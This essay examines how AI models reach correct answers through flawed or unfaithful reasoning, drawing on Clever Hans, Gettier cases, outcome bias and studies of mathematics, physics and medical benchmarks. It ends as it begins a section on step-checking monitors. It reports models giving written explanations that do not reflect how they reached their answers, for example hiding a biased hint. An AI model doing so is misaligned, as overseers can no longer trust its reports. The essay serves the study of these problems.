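# Right answers from wrong reasoning, and whether feedback can stop the error recurring

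## What separates a right decision from a rightly reasoned one?

An AI system can give a correct answer for bad reasons. It may recall the answer and invent a derivation, make two mistakes that cancel, or respond to a cue that merely tends to appear with the right label. Anyone who grades only the answers will count all of these as successes. The same method can later fail on a case where the luck or the cue is missing, and the people responsible for the system then have to find a correction that keeps the error from returning. Psychologists encountered this problem in a horse long before computers existed.

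### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse who became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, Mr. von Osten, had trained him to answer questions by tapping his right forefoot, and the horse seemed able to read, count, add, give the weekday of a date and say which note spoiled a chord. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the tests that showed he could not. Pfungst compared the horse's answers when the questioner knew the answer with his answers to the same kinds of question when nobody present knew it.

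When a number card faced the horse and no human could see it, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, against 29 out of 31 when the two men knew both numbers. Across all the series of tests, he scored between 90 and 100% when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when the questioner did not. Pfungst attributed those few correct answers to chance.

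Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, a questioner would bend his head and trunk slightly forward, and Hans would start tapping. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. These movements were involuntary. Von Osten's own theory was that Hans could hear questions spoken only inwardly. As far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never looked at the objects he was supposed to count.

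In Hans's ordinary performances the questioner always knew the answer, so the jerk of the questioner's head always accompanied the right number. More correct answers of that kind could not have shown whether the horse was adding or watching. Finding out required a test that separated the cue from the right answer, and such tests are easy to get wrong. In one series on calendar dates, Hans got 4 out of 14 right although the questioner did not know the answers, but the horse's keeper was present and knew them, so he could have supplied the cue.

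### Four combinations, and the one that hides

Reasoning is sound, in the sense used here, when each step holds and the steps together support the decision, given what the decider could know at the time. Whether the decision then turns out right is a separate fact about it. Take a traveller with a train to catch:

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right outcome** | She looks up today's timetable, leaves in good time and catches the train. | She reads last year's timetable, the departure happens to be the same this year, and she catches the train. |
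| **Wrong outcome** | She looks up today's timetable, leaves in good time, and a fallen tree closes the line. | She reads last year's timetable, the train now leaves ten minutes earlier, and she misses it. |

The bottom-left cell should be empty in mathematics, since a valid proof from true premises cannot end in a falsehood. Cases appear there when a decision's outcome depends partly on chance, or when the answer key is wrong and a grader using it would mark a sound solution as a failure. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models, and judged 16 of the official answers to be incorrect or physically defective.

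Hans belongs in the top-right cell, and so do the AI decisions at issue here. The current name for them is *flawed positives*. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, give a formal definition. Let a model answer a question through the steps $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ and arrive at the answer $\hat{a}$, and let $a^*$ be the true answer. The solution is a flawed positive if

$$\hat{a} = a^* \quad \text{and} \quad \exists\, t \in \{1, \dots, n\} \text{ such that step } x_t \text{ is invalid.}$$

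In words: the answer is right and at least one step is bad.

The definition comes from work on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a common way of training language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a batch of solutions to a problem, and each solution receives $+1$ if its final answer matches the answer key and $-1$ if it does not. Training then makes solutions that scored above the batch average more likely and the others less likely. The reward does not depend on the steps, so a correct guess receives the same reward as a proof.

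### Errors that carry the answer and errors that do not

One bad step anywhere is a low bar, and the formal definition puts two very different things together.

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. This is a *decisive* error, meaning that without it nothing is left to support the answer. Now suppose another pupil adds 17 and 25, carries the one properly, writes 42 and remarks that both numbers are prime. This is an *incidental* error, because 25 is not prime but the sum doesn't depend on the remark. Both pupils have produced a flawed positive under the formula above, but only the first pupil's error is likely to lead to a wrong answer in the next exercise.

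Yeadon and colleagues had three recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) write numbered solutions to 79 of the physics questions. Of these solutions, 24 contained an error but still reached the right answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model corrected it before concluding. In seven, it was in a supplementary claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not change the conclusion. In the remaining two, the error was decisive.

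One of the two questions concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge, and asked in part whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model answered "down", reasoning that the *amplitude* decreases, which is a different quantity. The mute's added mass does lower the frequency, so the answer was correct. The other question asked how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that all the non-zero values come in exactly equal pairs, and then used a wrong frequency. The two values it treated as equal are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so its count was still correct.

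A count of two is too small to give a rate, and Yeadon and colleagues do not offer it as one. The sorting also takes judgement. They told their annotators to mark the *first* false step and deliberately did not ask which step was most responsible for the answer, because people judge that less reliably. Even on whether a solution contained any error, their physicists and a parallel debate between AI models agreed on only 79.3% of the solutions that both had labelled. Automatic judges tend to be too strict. Ding and colleagues found that many models, when asked to spot flawed positives, object to trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction. Any figure for how common flawed positives are therefore depends heavily on whether it includes those with only incidental flaws. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) distinguishes six kinds of flaw.

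### Written, computed and justifying reasons

So far, "the reasoning" has meant whatever is written down. For an AI system, "reasoning" can mean three things, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion.

A language model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, is the text it produces before its answer as it works through the problem step by step. Developers have models do this mainly because it improves their answers, but a person or another model can also inspect the text. The written steps influence the words that follow, so they can affect the answer, but the answer doesn't necessarily depend on them.

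The system's computation is the internal process that actually produces the answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and an internal feature associated with Texas becomes active along the way. When the experimenters suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used a representation of Texas to reach its original answer, and this evidence doesn't depend on any explanation the model wrote.

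For systems that write nothing, such as image classifiers, the usual tool is *attribution*, which gives each part of the input, down to single pixels, a share of the responsibility for the decision. Researchers typically display the result as a heatmap over the image. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) surveys the early methods and describes some that change the input slightly and record how the output changes, and others that trace the output back through the layers of the network.

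Finally, there is the reasoning that would *justify* the answer, which depends on the problem and not on the system. For example, 16 goes into 64 four times whether or not anybody thinks of it.

Stated reasoning is *faithful* when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Šekrst and Geld put this in causal terms, calling an explanation faithful when it gives an internal state the role that state actually plays. Faithfulness and soundness are independent. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by internally deleting the matching digits. If it writes "cancel the sixes, leaving 1/4", the explanation is faithful but the reasoning is unsound. If it writes "divide top and bottom by 16, leaving 1/4", the stated reasoning is sound but unfaithful, because the model didn't get its answer by dividing.

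The second case is harder to correct because the written reasoning contains no flaw, so someone who reads only the page will conclude that there is nothing to fix. In the first case, a reader who knows fractions can see the error. Under the formula, the second case counts as a flawed positive only if the steps $x_t$ are the computed ones rather than the written ones. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which a biased hint in the prompt swayed a model's answer, but the chain of thought never mentioned the hint.

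### Luck and basing in philosophy

Philosophers have their own version of the top-right cell. On an old account, knowledge is true belief with a good justification. Edmund Gettier's paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) gives two counterexamples.

In the first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, choosing the city at random. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Both conclusions are true and Smith has good grounds for both,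 yet almost no one would say he *knows* either of them.

Smith's inferences are all valid, but they rest on a false premise that he was justified in trusting. Whether his reasoning counts as a flawed positive therefore depends on what "invalid" covers. Ding and colleagues write "logically invalid", which, read strictly, would not cover Smith's reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues count any step that commits to a false claim, so their definition does cover it. The wider reading is more useful for AI systems, whose errors are often false statements of fact inside a well-formed argument.

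Gettier's Smith at least bases his conclusion on his evidence. Someone can also have a good reason for a decision but make it on a different basis. For example, a doctor has a laboratory report on her desk that shows a bacterial infection. She prescribes an antibiotic, which is the right treatment, but she has not taken in the report and prescribes antibiotics to everyone with a cough. Epistemologists say that her belief in the treatment has *propositional* justification, because she possesses a good reason for it, but lacks *doxastic* justification, because she does not base the belief on that reason. A model that writes out a good derivation but gets its answer from memory is a similar case.

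A natural way to test from outside what a decision rests on is to change the reason and see whether the decision changes. Given a patient with a cough and a clean report, the doctor still writes a prescription, which suggests that the decision doesn't rest on the report. Robert Nozick made a related idea, which Šekrst and Geld take up, a condition on knowledge. A belief is *sensitive* if the believer would not hold it if it were false.

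Sensitivity to the truth is not enough to make a decision rightly reasoned. When Hans could see a questioner who knew the answer, his tapping was sensitive to the truth, because a different sum would have changed when the questioner's head moved and so when Hans stopped. But his answers tracked the sum only through the questioner's arithmetic. He failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and only a test that broke the link in this way could reveal that he depended on it.

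People do not reliably report their own reasons either. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 "choice blindness" experiment by Johansson and colleagues. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the pictures. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. Later work suggests that such reports draw partly on real traces of the decision, but a fluent account can still be mistaken.

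### Judging decisions by how they turned out

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found that people do not draw this distinction well, even when they have every fact they need. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

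The physician knew the same things in both versions, so the quality of the decision was the same. But the students rated it 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of the pairs and lower in 9.3%.

A later experiment used a choice about money, so hidden medical knowledge could not justify rating the same choice differently depending on its outcome. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated choosing the gamble at 7.5 when it paid and −6.5 when it did not. The outcome of the option he had not chosen also affected the ratings. Subjects gave taking the $200 a rating of 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

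Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment in a preregistered study of 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one version of the heart operation. People rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure, by 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did, both large effects. The study used only one scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without hearing the outcome, so it cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

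Of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked, seven said that outcomes *should not* count, yet those seven still showed outcome bias. In the replication, most people said that outcomes *should* count, with averages above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 participants leaned the other way, and they showed the bias too, at 0.64 standard deviations with a wide margin of error. So for most of the replication sample, the bias looks more like a different standard than a failure to meet their own, though they stated that standard after rating the decision.

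People who judge a decision by its outcome are not entirely wrong. Baron and Hershey name two situations in which an outcome is fair evidence. In the first, the judge doesn't know what the decider knew, so a good result suggests good information. In the second, the decider makes a run of similar decisions and learns about the odds from the results. Someone who uses an AI model is nearly always in the first situation because they can't see the computation, so a right answer is some evidence that the method is good. How strong that evidence is depends on how often a bad method would have given the same answer under the same conditions. When Hans's questioner knew the answer, a bad method would nearly always have produced it, so his right answers were weak evidence of a good method.

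### Why a right answer is not enough

A method can be used again after a decision is made, so its results on other cases matter too. For the fraction 16/64, crossing out the sixes gives the same correct answer, 1/4, as dividing top and bottom by 16. But there are 360 proper fractions with the same pattern, meaning two digits above and two below, no zeros, and the last digit on top equal to the first digit underneath. Crossing out the shared digit gives the right value for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The method would get a perfect score on a test made up of those four, but its accuracy on the whole set is about 1%.

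In machine learning, the systematic version of this is called a *shortcut*. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) divides the features of an input into those relevant to the task and those that are not. A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the right answer is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. The survey's running example is a model that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds do appear mostly in front of water, so the model can score well using the background alone, but it then misclassifies a landbird photographed by a lake. Other spurious correlations exist only in the data, as when all the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature. Samek and Müller report a close parallel to Clever Hans in a prize-winning image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright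 watermark.

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. If the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the water would be the proper evidence and the shape of the beak would be the spurious cue. Someone therefore has to specify the right reasons, which a list of right answers doesn't include, before anyone can correct a model for using the wrong ones.

Luck fails in the same way as a shortcut, but with less warning. In the spectrum question, the model's reasoning relied on the false assumption that all the non-zero values come in equal pairs. With the limit at 14, this error did not change the answer. If the limit were 11.82, between two values the model treated as equal, the correct count would be two, made up of the zero value and one other. The pairing assumption can only give an odd count, because it adds pairs to the single zero value.

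## How often are right answers reached by flawed reasoning, and in what ways?

A bad method can give a right answer, as when crossing out the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* sorts the ways language models do this into six types. The researchers used RLVR to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rewarding only its final answers. They then collected four of its solutions to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks (standard collections of test problems). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from Google, drafted a list of ways a faulty solution could still end correctly. Four PhD students then went through the solutions by hand and revised the list.

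| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | The model divides an equation by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero. The solution is *x* = 2, so no harm follows. |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | A wrong method gives a probability of 9/20 where the true value is 7/22. The question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way. |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | The model finds that *n*² + *n* is even for *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and declares it even for every *n*. |
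| Miracle steps | 21 | A wrong equation gives *x* = −827, and the next line states *x* = 73, which is correct. |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Looking for a triangle's largest area, the model assumes that the triangle is equilateral. In this problem the largest one is. |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | The model finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of *x*. |

One solution can contain several of these flaws. In one olympiad problem, the model had to find every pair of functions *f* and *g* on the positive integers that satisfies a certain equation. After two failed guesses, it wrote down the correct pair, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, without deriving it (a miracle step). It checked the pair only for *n* = 1 and assumed it held for all *n*. Then, while trying to rule out other pairs, it applied *f* twice to *n* and got *n*² instead of *n*, but this error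 didn't change the answer.

The six types differ a good deal in severity. Outcome irrelevance is mostly incidental error, as described in section one. When an argument neglects a precondition, adding a line such as "*x* is not zero" often repairs it. Miracle steps and numerical coincidences are decisive errors and make up 43 of the 131 counted cases. The other two types are of intermediate severity. Testing three values is a good way to find a rule but doesn't prove it, so the severity of the error depends on whether the question required a proof.

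Even a careful reader can miss a coincidence that makes flawed reasoning produce the right answer. In one problem, a point goes through six rounds of three moves each (a reflection, a shift upwards and another reflection), and the solver must work back from its final position to its starting one. The model counted each move as a round, so it undid only two rounds when it believed it had undone six. In this process, every two rounds return the point to where it was, so undoing two rounds gives the same position as undoing six. The model's answer was therefore right, but nothing in its solution showed that it had noticed this pattern.

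### Answers that do not come from the derivation

No derivation leads from −827 to 73, so in a miracle step the right answer has to come from somewhere else. To test whether the model already had the answer available, the researchers had it give a final answer with no written reasoning. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable outputs as the model writes, to collect its top 64 candidates for each problem, and checked whether the true answer was among them.

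The right answer was among the model's guesses for between 33% and 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems that had produced miracle steps, which are unexplained jumps in the written reasoning, and 63% for problems where other kinds of flawed reasoning had led to a right answer. Chance does not explain these rates. Answers in the AIME, an American school maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model therefore has some information about the answer that does not come through the written steps, and it has this information more often on problems that produced miracle steps.

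The paper favours memory as a major source of that information. The model may have seen the question and its answer during training, and be able to recall the answer but not rebuild the derivation. The paper argues that the problems are not easy, because the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition-level sets at the first attempt even when it is allowed to reason. It also argues that the answers are not easy to guess. The answers in OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) include formulas and whole functions, yet the true answer appeared among the candidates about as often there as elsewhere.

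That is a reasonable case, but the probe can't settle it, and the paper describes the link to memory as a correlation. The model would not necessarily have picked an answer just because it appears somewhere on a list of 64. The true answer was also available in 63% of the flawed solutions that had no miracle step. The candidate lists give some reason for doubt too. For an AIME problem from 2024 with the answer 809, the candidates included 1012, 1518 and 506, which are a half, three quarters and a quarter of 2024. The right answer is itself about two fifths of 2024. A model that tried simple fractions of the 2024 in the question would produce much the same list without remembering the problem. Running the probe on problems written after the model's training would help to distinguish memory from this kind of guessing.

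### Rates in mathematics

The highest rates come from olympiad problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built MathOlympiadEval, a dataset that includes 146 problems with a definite final answer. They took these problems from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and an online forum for competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for final answers, wrote the solutions. Mathematics graduate students with long competition experience judged the reasoning with the official solutions at hand, and different people reviewed each judgement in three rounds.

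The models answered 117 of the 146 problems correctly (80.1%), but the judges found sound reasoning behind only 58 of those answers (39.7% of all problems). The other 59, about half of the correct answers, had unsound reasoning, making them flawed positives.

On the IMO problems, the models gave 13 right answers, but the judges did not accept the reasoning behind any of them. A typical problem of this kind asks for all functions or all numbers with some property. A few trials are often enough to find the answer, and nearly all the difficulty lies in proving that nothing else has the property. A model can therefore guess the right answer without doing the hard part.

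Within a single study, too, flawed reasoning behind right answers tends to be more common on harder problems. In the human labels from *Curing Miracle Steps*, pooled over two trained versions of Qwen3-4B, 44 of 316 right answers (14%) had flawed reasoning on MATH-500, a set of high-school competition problems, compared with 29 of 71 (41%) on the AIME and 124 of 236 (53%) on OlympiadBench. The AMC is an exception, with a higher share than the AIME (107 of 236, or 45%) even though it is the easier contest that leads up to it.

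*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that the flawed-positive rate rose with difficulty. Its human judges could ignore small errors that did not affect the answer. Under that milder rule, two small models specialised in mathematics had rates of 16.0% and 25.9% on the AIME, but these are imprecise because they represent only 4 of 25 right answers and 7 of 27. The smallest mathematics model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower rate than a general-purpose model with 70 billion, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

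Do stronger models still do this? *Curing Miracle Steps* also reports a trial of four leading models from 2025 on 32 especially treacherous questions. The small baseline model had answered each of these correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and every one of its right answers had been a flawed positive. Each leading model had one try per question, and people checked the results:

| Model | Right answers | Of these, flawed |
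|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 29 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 26 | 11 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 |

These rates overstate how often models reach right answers by flawed reasoning in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that each have a faulty route to the right answer. They do show that much stronger models take such routes when they exist. On one question, about two rectangles with four corners on a single line, all the models assumed one order for those corners without considering the others. The figure for o4-mini is less certain because its solutions were so short that the annotators sometimes had trouble judging them. The exact proportions date from 2025 and all four models now have successors, but newer models still produce flawed positives, as the physics solutions of Yeadon and colleagues showed.

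### When only two answers are possible

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for mathematics. When models solved MATH-500 problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model tested. In a second task, models read two replies to the same request, wrote a critique and chose the better one. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of the correct verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% of those by a 7-billion-parameter model built for such judging.

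In one example, a model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human reviewer also preferred the first, but mainly because the second contained historical errors, which the model had missed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues explain the contrast by the number of possible answers. A mathematical problem has a vast number of wrong answers, so bad reasoning rarely produces the right one, whereas a judge with two options would be right half the time by guessing at random. Their measure probably inflates the second set of figures somewhat, because a critique counted as sound only if its main points matched those of the human reviewer, and two people can prefer the same text for different good reasons.

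Questions with only two possible answers do not guarantee a high rate of flawed reasoning behind right answers. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked models whether definitions from an international standard were correct. Some definitions were genuine, and the researchers had falsified others by swapping a word or deleting a phrase. For each model, they read the explanations for 50 correct verdicts on genuine definitions and 50 on falsified ones. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.2 gave no faulty explanations. With it off, 16% of its explanations were faulty for genuine definitions and 12% for falsified ones. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 20% and 12%, respectively.

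Even when a model's explanation is correct, it may not be the reason for the model's answer. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 96.2% of the falsified definitions, but it also rejected 83.7% of the genuine ones. In 44 of the 50 cases that the researchers read, it identified the fault they had planted. Because it rejected most definitions of both kinds, however, it might have rejected those anyway. Its reasoning would then be sound but unfaithful, and a count of written flaws would miss this.

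### Why the figures disagree

Some of the spread is plain arithmetic. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share $s$ of the problems and gets all of those right, and suppose that an unsound attempt still hits the right answer with probability $g$. The share of flawed positives among its right answers is then

$$F = \frac{g(1-s)}{s + g(1-s)}.$$

If $g$ is 5%, a model that reasons soundly on 90% of the problems has an $F$ of about 0.6%, and one that reasons soundly on only 30% has an $F$ of about 10%. Flawed reasoning reaches the right answer equally often in both cases, but the second model produces more of it and fewer sound solutions. If $g$ rises to 50%, as with a coin toss between two options, $F$ rises to about 5% for the first model and 54% for the second. Harder problems and fewer possible answers therefore both raise $F$, which is the direction the studies report.

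In mathematics, however, the number of possible answers can't be the main factor. The judges rejected 88 solutions in MathOlympiadEval, and 59 of those had the right answer. This makes $g$ 67%, even though a random guess would almost never succeed on these problems. Recall or estimation of the kind the direct-answer probe detected could explain part of this rate.

The rest probably comes from what "unsound" means. Guo and colleagues reject a solution if any step fails to follow from the problem and the steps before it. A derivation that is correct except for one unproved claim fails this test but usually still reaches the right answer. A strict standard thus lowers $s$ and raises $g$, and both changes increase $F$. Counting only decisive errors would remove nearly all of the flawed positives among the physics solutions in section one.

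A narrower test can find a much lower rate. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from six models' reasoning on multiple-choice questions, mostly about history and politics, and had another model judge which option the remaining text supported. The text failed to support the model's own answer in 0.9 to 3.1% of cases in English, depending on the model, and in 8.5 to 13.3% in Korean. This test misses false statements that support the chosen option, so it catches much less than an expert looking for errors would. The rates also include wrong answers, where mismatches were more common. They are rough, because the judging model chose the same option as the human annotators on only 15 of the 24 items used to check it.

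A judge given a list of faults to look for will also find more of them than one that checks a solution against a reference solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge in both of the conflicting results on MATH-500. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave it the reference solution, and it found almost nothing wrong. *Curing Miracle Steps* gave it a list of the six types of flaw and told it to look for errors, logical gaps and imprecise points. It objected to 94 of the 316 right answers, about 30%. Human annotators objected to 44, or 14%, which lies between the judge's two rates. The solutions came from different models, which must explain some of the gap between the two results.

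The method of counting also matters. Pass@N, a common measure of a model's potential, counts a problem as solved if any of *N* attempts ends in the right answer, so more attempts mean more chances to get it right by luck. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the outcome-trained Qwen3-4B solved about 58% of the 2024 AIME problems by this measure, but only 26.7% when at least one right answer also had to pass a check of its reasoning. For more than half of the problems counted as solved, none of the model's right answers passed the check.

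Some published figures combine flawed positives with other kinds of error. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* reports a mismatch between answer and reasoning in 38% of 480 attempts at ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. A judging model scored whether the written reasoning showed an understanding of the concept, without regard to the answer. The 38% includes both right answers from flawed reasoning and wrong answers from a model that understood the rule but applied it incorrectly, so it is only an upper limit on the share of attempts that were flawed positives.

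### Right diagnoses with faulty rationales

In medicine, the reasoning behind an answer matters because the next patient will differ from the last. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images, on 207 questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. Each question showed a clinical image and offered five possible answers. The model had to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and reason to an answer, in three separate sections. Nine physicians divided the questions by specialty and graded each section as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the journal's official explanation for reference.

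GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians, working without reference books or the internet, answered 77.8% correctly, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the physicians found a flaw in at least one section of about 60 of the model's 169 right answers (35.5%). They found flaws in the image description in 27.2% of the right answers, in the reasoning in 12.4% and in the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

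Two cases show how different these flaws can be. In one, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis and gave several pieces of evidence for it, but failed to see that two skin lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause. That mistake does not undermine the diagnosis. In the other, the patient's pupils responded differently to light and to a near object. The model chose the right condition without a sound reason for ruling out the Argyll Robertson pupil, which shows the same sign but has a very different cause. This error is more serious, because the same reasoning would lead to a misdiagnosis in a patient who did have an Argyll Robertson pupil.

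A second study suggests that a model can misread a picture and still name the disease partly because it can often answer without the picture. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, used questions from the United States medical licensing exam and similar sources. On 51 sample exam questions that came with an image, GPT-4V got 44 right, and the text-only GPT-4 got 33 right without seeing the images. For many of these questions, then, the patient's history and the list of options are enough. Choosing an answer on that basis may be good medicine, but a right answer is then weak evidence that the model understood the picture, and a mistaken description of the picture often doesn't change the answer. The journal's quiz may be harder to answer from the text alone, since it is built around its images.

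Yang and colleagues' findings on explanations seem at first to contradict the physicians' verdict. They had a doctor, a nurse and a medical student compare GPT-4V's explanations with those that experts had written for a commercial question bank, without telling them which was which. Of the 95 questions that the model got right, the raters had no preference on 61, preferred the expert's explanation on 19 and preferred the model's on 15.

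However, choosing the better of two explanations is different from checking one for errors. The raters looked for specific mistakes, such as a misread image, only in the 55 explanations that led to wrong answers, so they did not check the explanations for right answers for the flaws that Jin and colleagues found. They did rate 15 of the 95 explanations for right answers as lacking an interpretation of the image sufficient to support the choice. Both studies tested GPT-4V between late 2023 and early 2024, so their percentages don't describe current models. The method, especially withholding the image, can still be used.

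The 35.5% could be too high or too low even for GPT-4V. The grade "partially correct" covered minor inaccuracies that do not change the overall reading of an image, so some of the flaws are probably incidental. The model was instructed to be concise, which makes omissions more likely. Nobody graded the physicians' own rationales, so the study doesn't show whether doctors who pick the right option reason any better. When a second physician graded 34 of the cases, agreement with the first was only moderate on the image descriptions.

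Jin and colleagues also found that the physicians who answered more of the questions correctly themselves tended to report a larger share of the hidden flaws (a rank correlation of 0.92 across the nine graders). The most likely explanation is that graders who could not have solved a case are also less able to see the flaws in reasoning that reaches the correct answer. But each physician had a different specialty and different questions, so there may be other causes.

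## Can a checker find the flaw when the answer is right?

Most of the counts so far come from people who read solutions line by line. This work is slow and expensive, and people can miss flaws too. Developers therefore give much of it to a *monitor*, a model that checks another model's reasoning for errors. A wrong answer strongly suggests that the reasoning contains an error, but the monitor doesn't have that clue with a flawed positive, because the answer is right.

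### How step checking works

In the usual setup, a model writes its solution in numbered steps. The checker receives the problem and the steps, and must name the first false step or report that there isn't one. Suppose the problem is to find the perimeter of a rectangle with sides 3 and 6, and the model writes: (1) The sides are 3 and 6. (2) The perimeter of a rectangle is the product of its sides. (3) 3 × 6 = 18, so the perimeter is 18. The checker should name step 2. The answer happens to be correct, because 2 × (3 + 6) is also 18.

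Suppose a checker reads 100 solutions, 20 of which contain an error. It flags 15 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 sound ones. In 9 of the 15 faulty solutions it flags, it correctly identifies the step that contains the error.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of faulty solutions that the checker flags | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Specificity | Share of sound solutions that it passes | 72 of 80 (90%) |
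| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | 82.5% |
| Precision | Share of its flags that fall on faulty solutions | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Exact localization | Share of faulty solutions that it flags at the right step | 9 of 20 (45%) |

Balanced accuracy is useful because plain accuracy overrates a checker that passes everything. Such a checker would judge 80 of the 100 solutions correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as for tossing a coin. Balanced accuracy can still hide a failure to find flaws in solutions with right answers. Suppose 15 of the 20 faulty solutions end in a wrong answer and 5 in a right one. A checker that catches 14 of the 15 but only 1 of the 5 still has a recall of 75%.

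The same thing can happen on *ProcessBench* (2024), a standard test of step checking made up of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which people marked the first error. A checker's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains, so a checker must do well on both to score well. Half of the solutions have right answers. The share of these with a faulty step runs from 3.5% on GSM8K, which has school word problems, to 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which has olympiad problems. Altogether there are 521 of these flawed positives and 1,700 solutions with wrong answers. More than three quarters of the faulty solutions therefore have wrong answers, and a checker that can work out the right answer can tell from this that they are faulty.

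### Eight monitors and 79 physics questions

Yeadon and colleagues collected the physics solutions that supplied the decisive and incidental errors in section one. They wanted to test whether giving a monitor the correct answer makes it better at checking the argument or only the conclusion.

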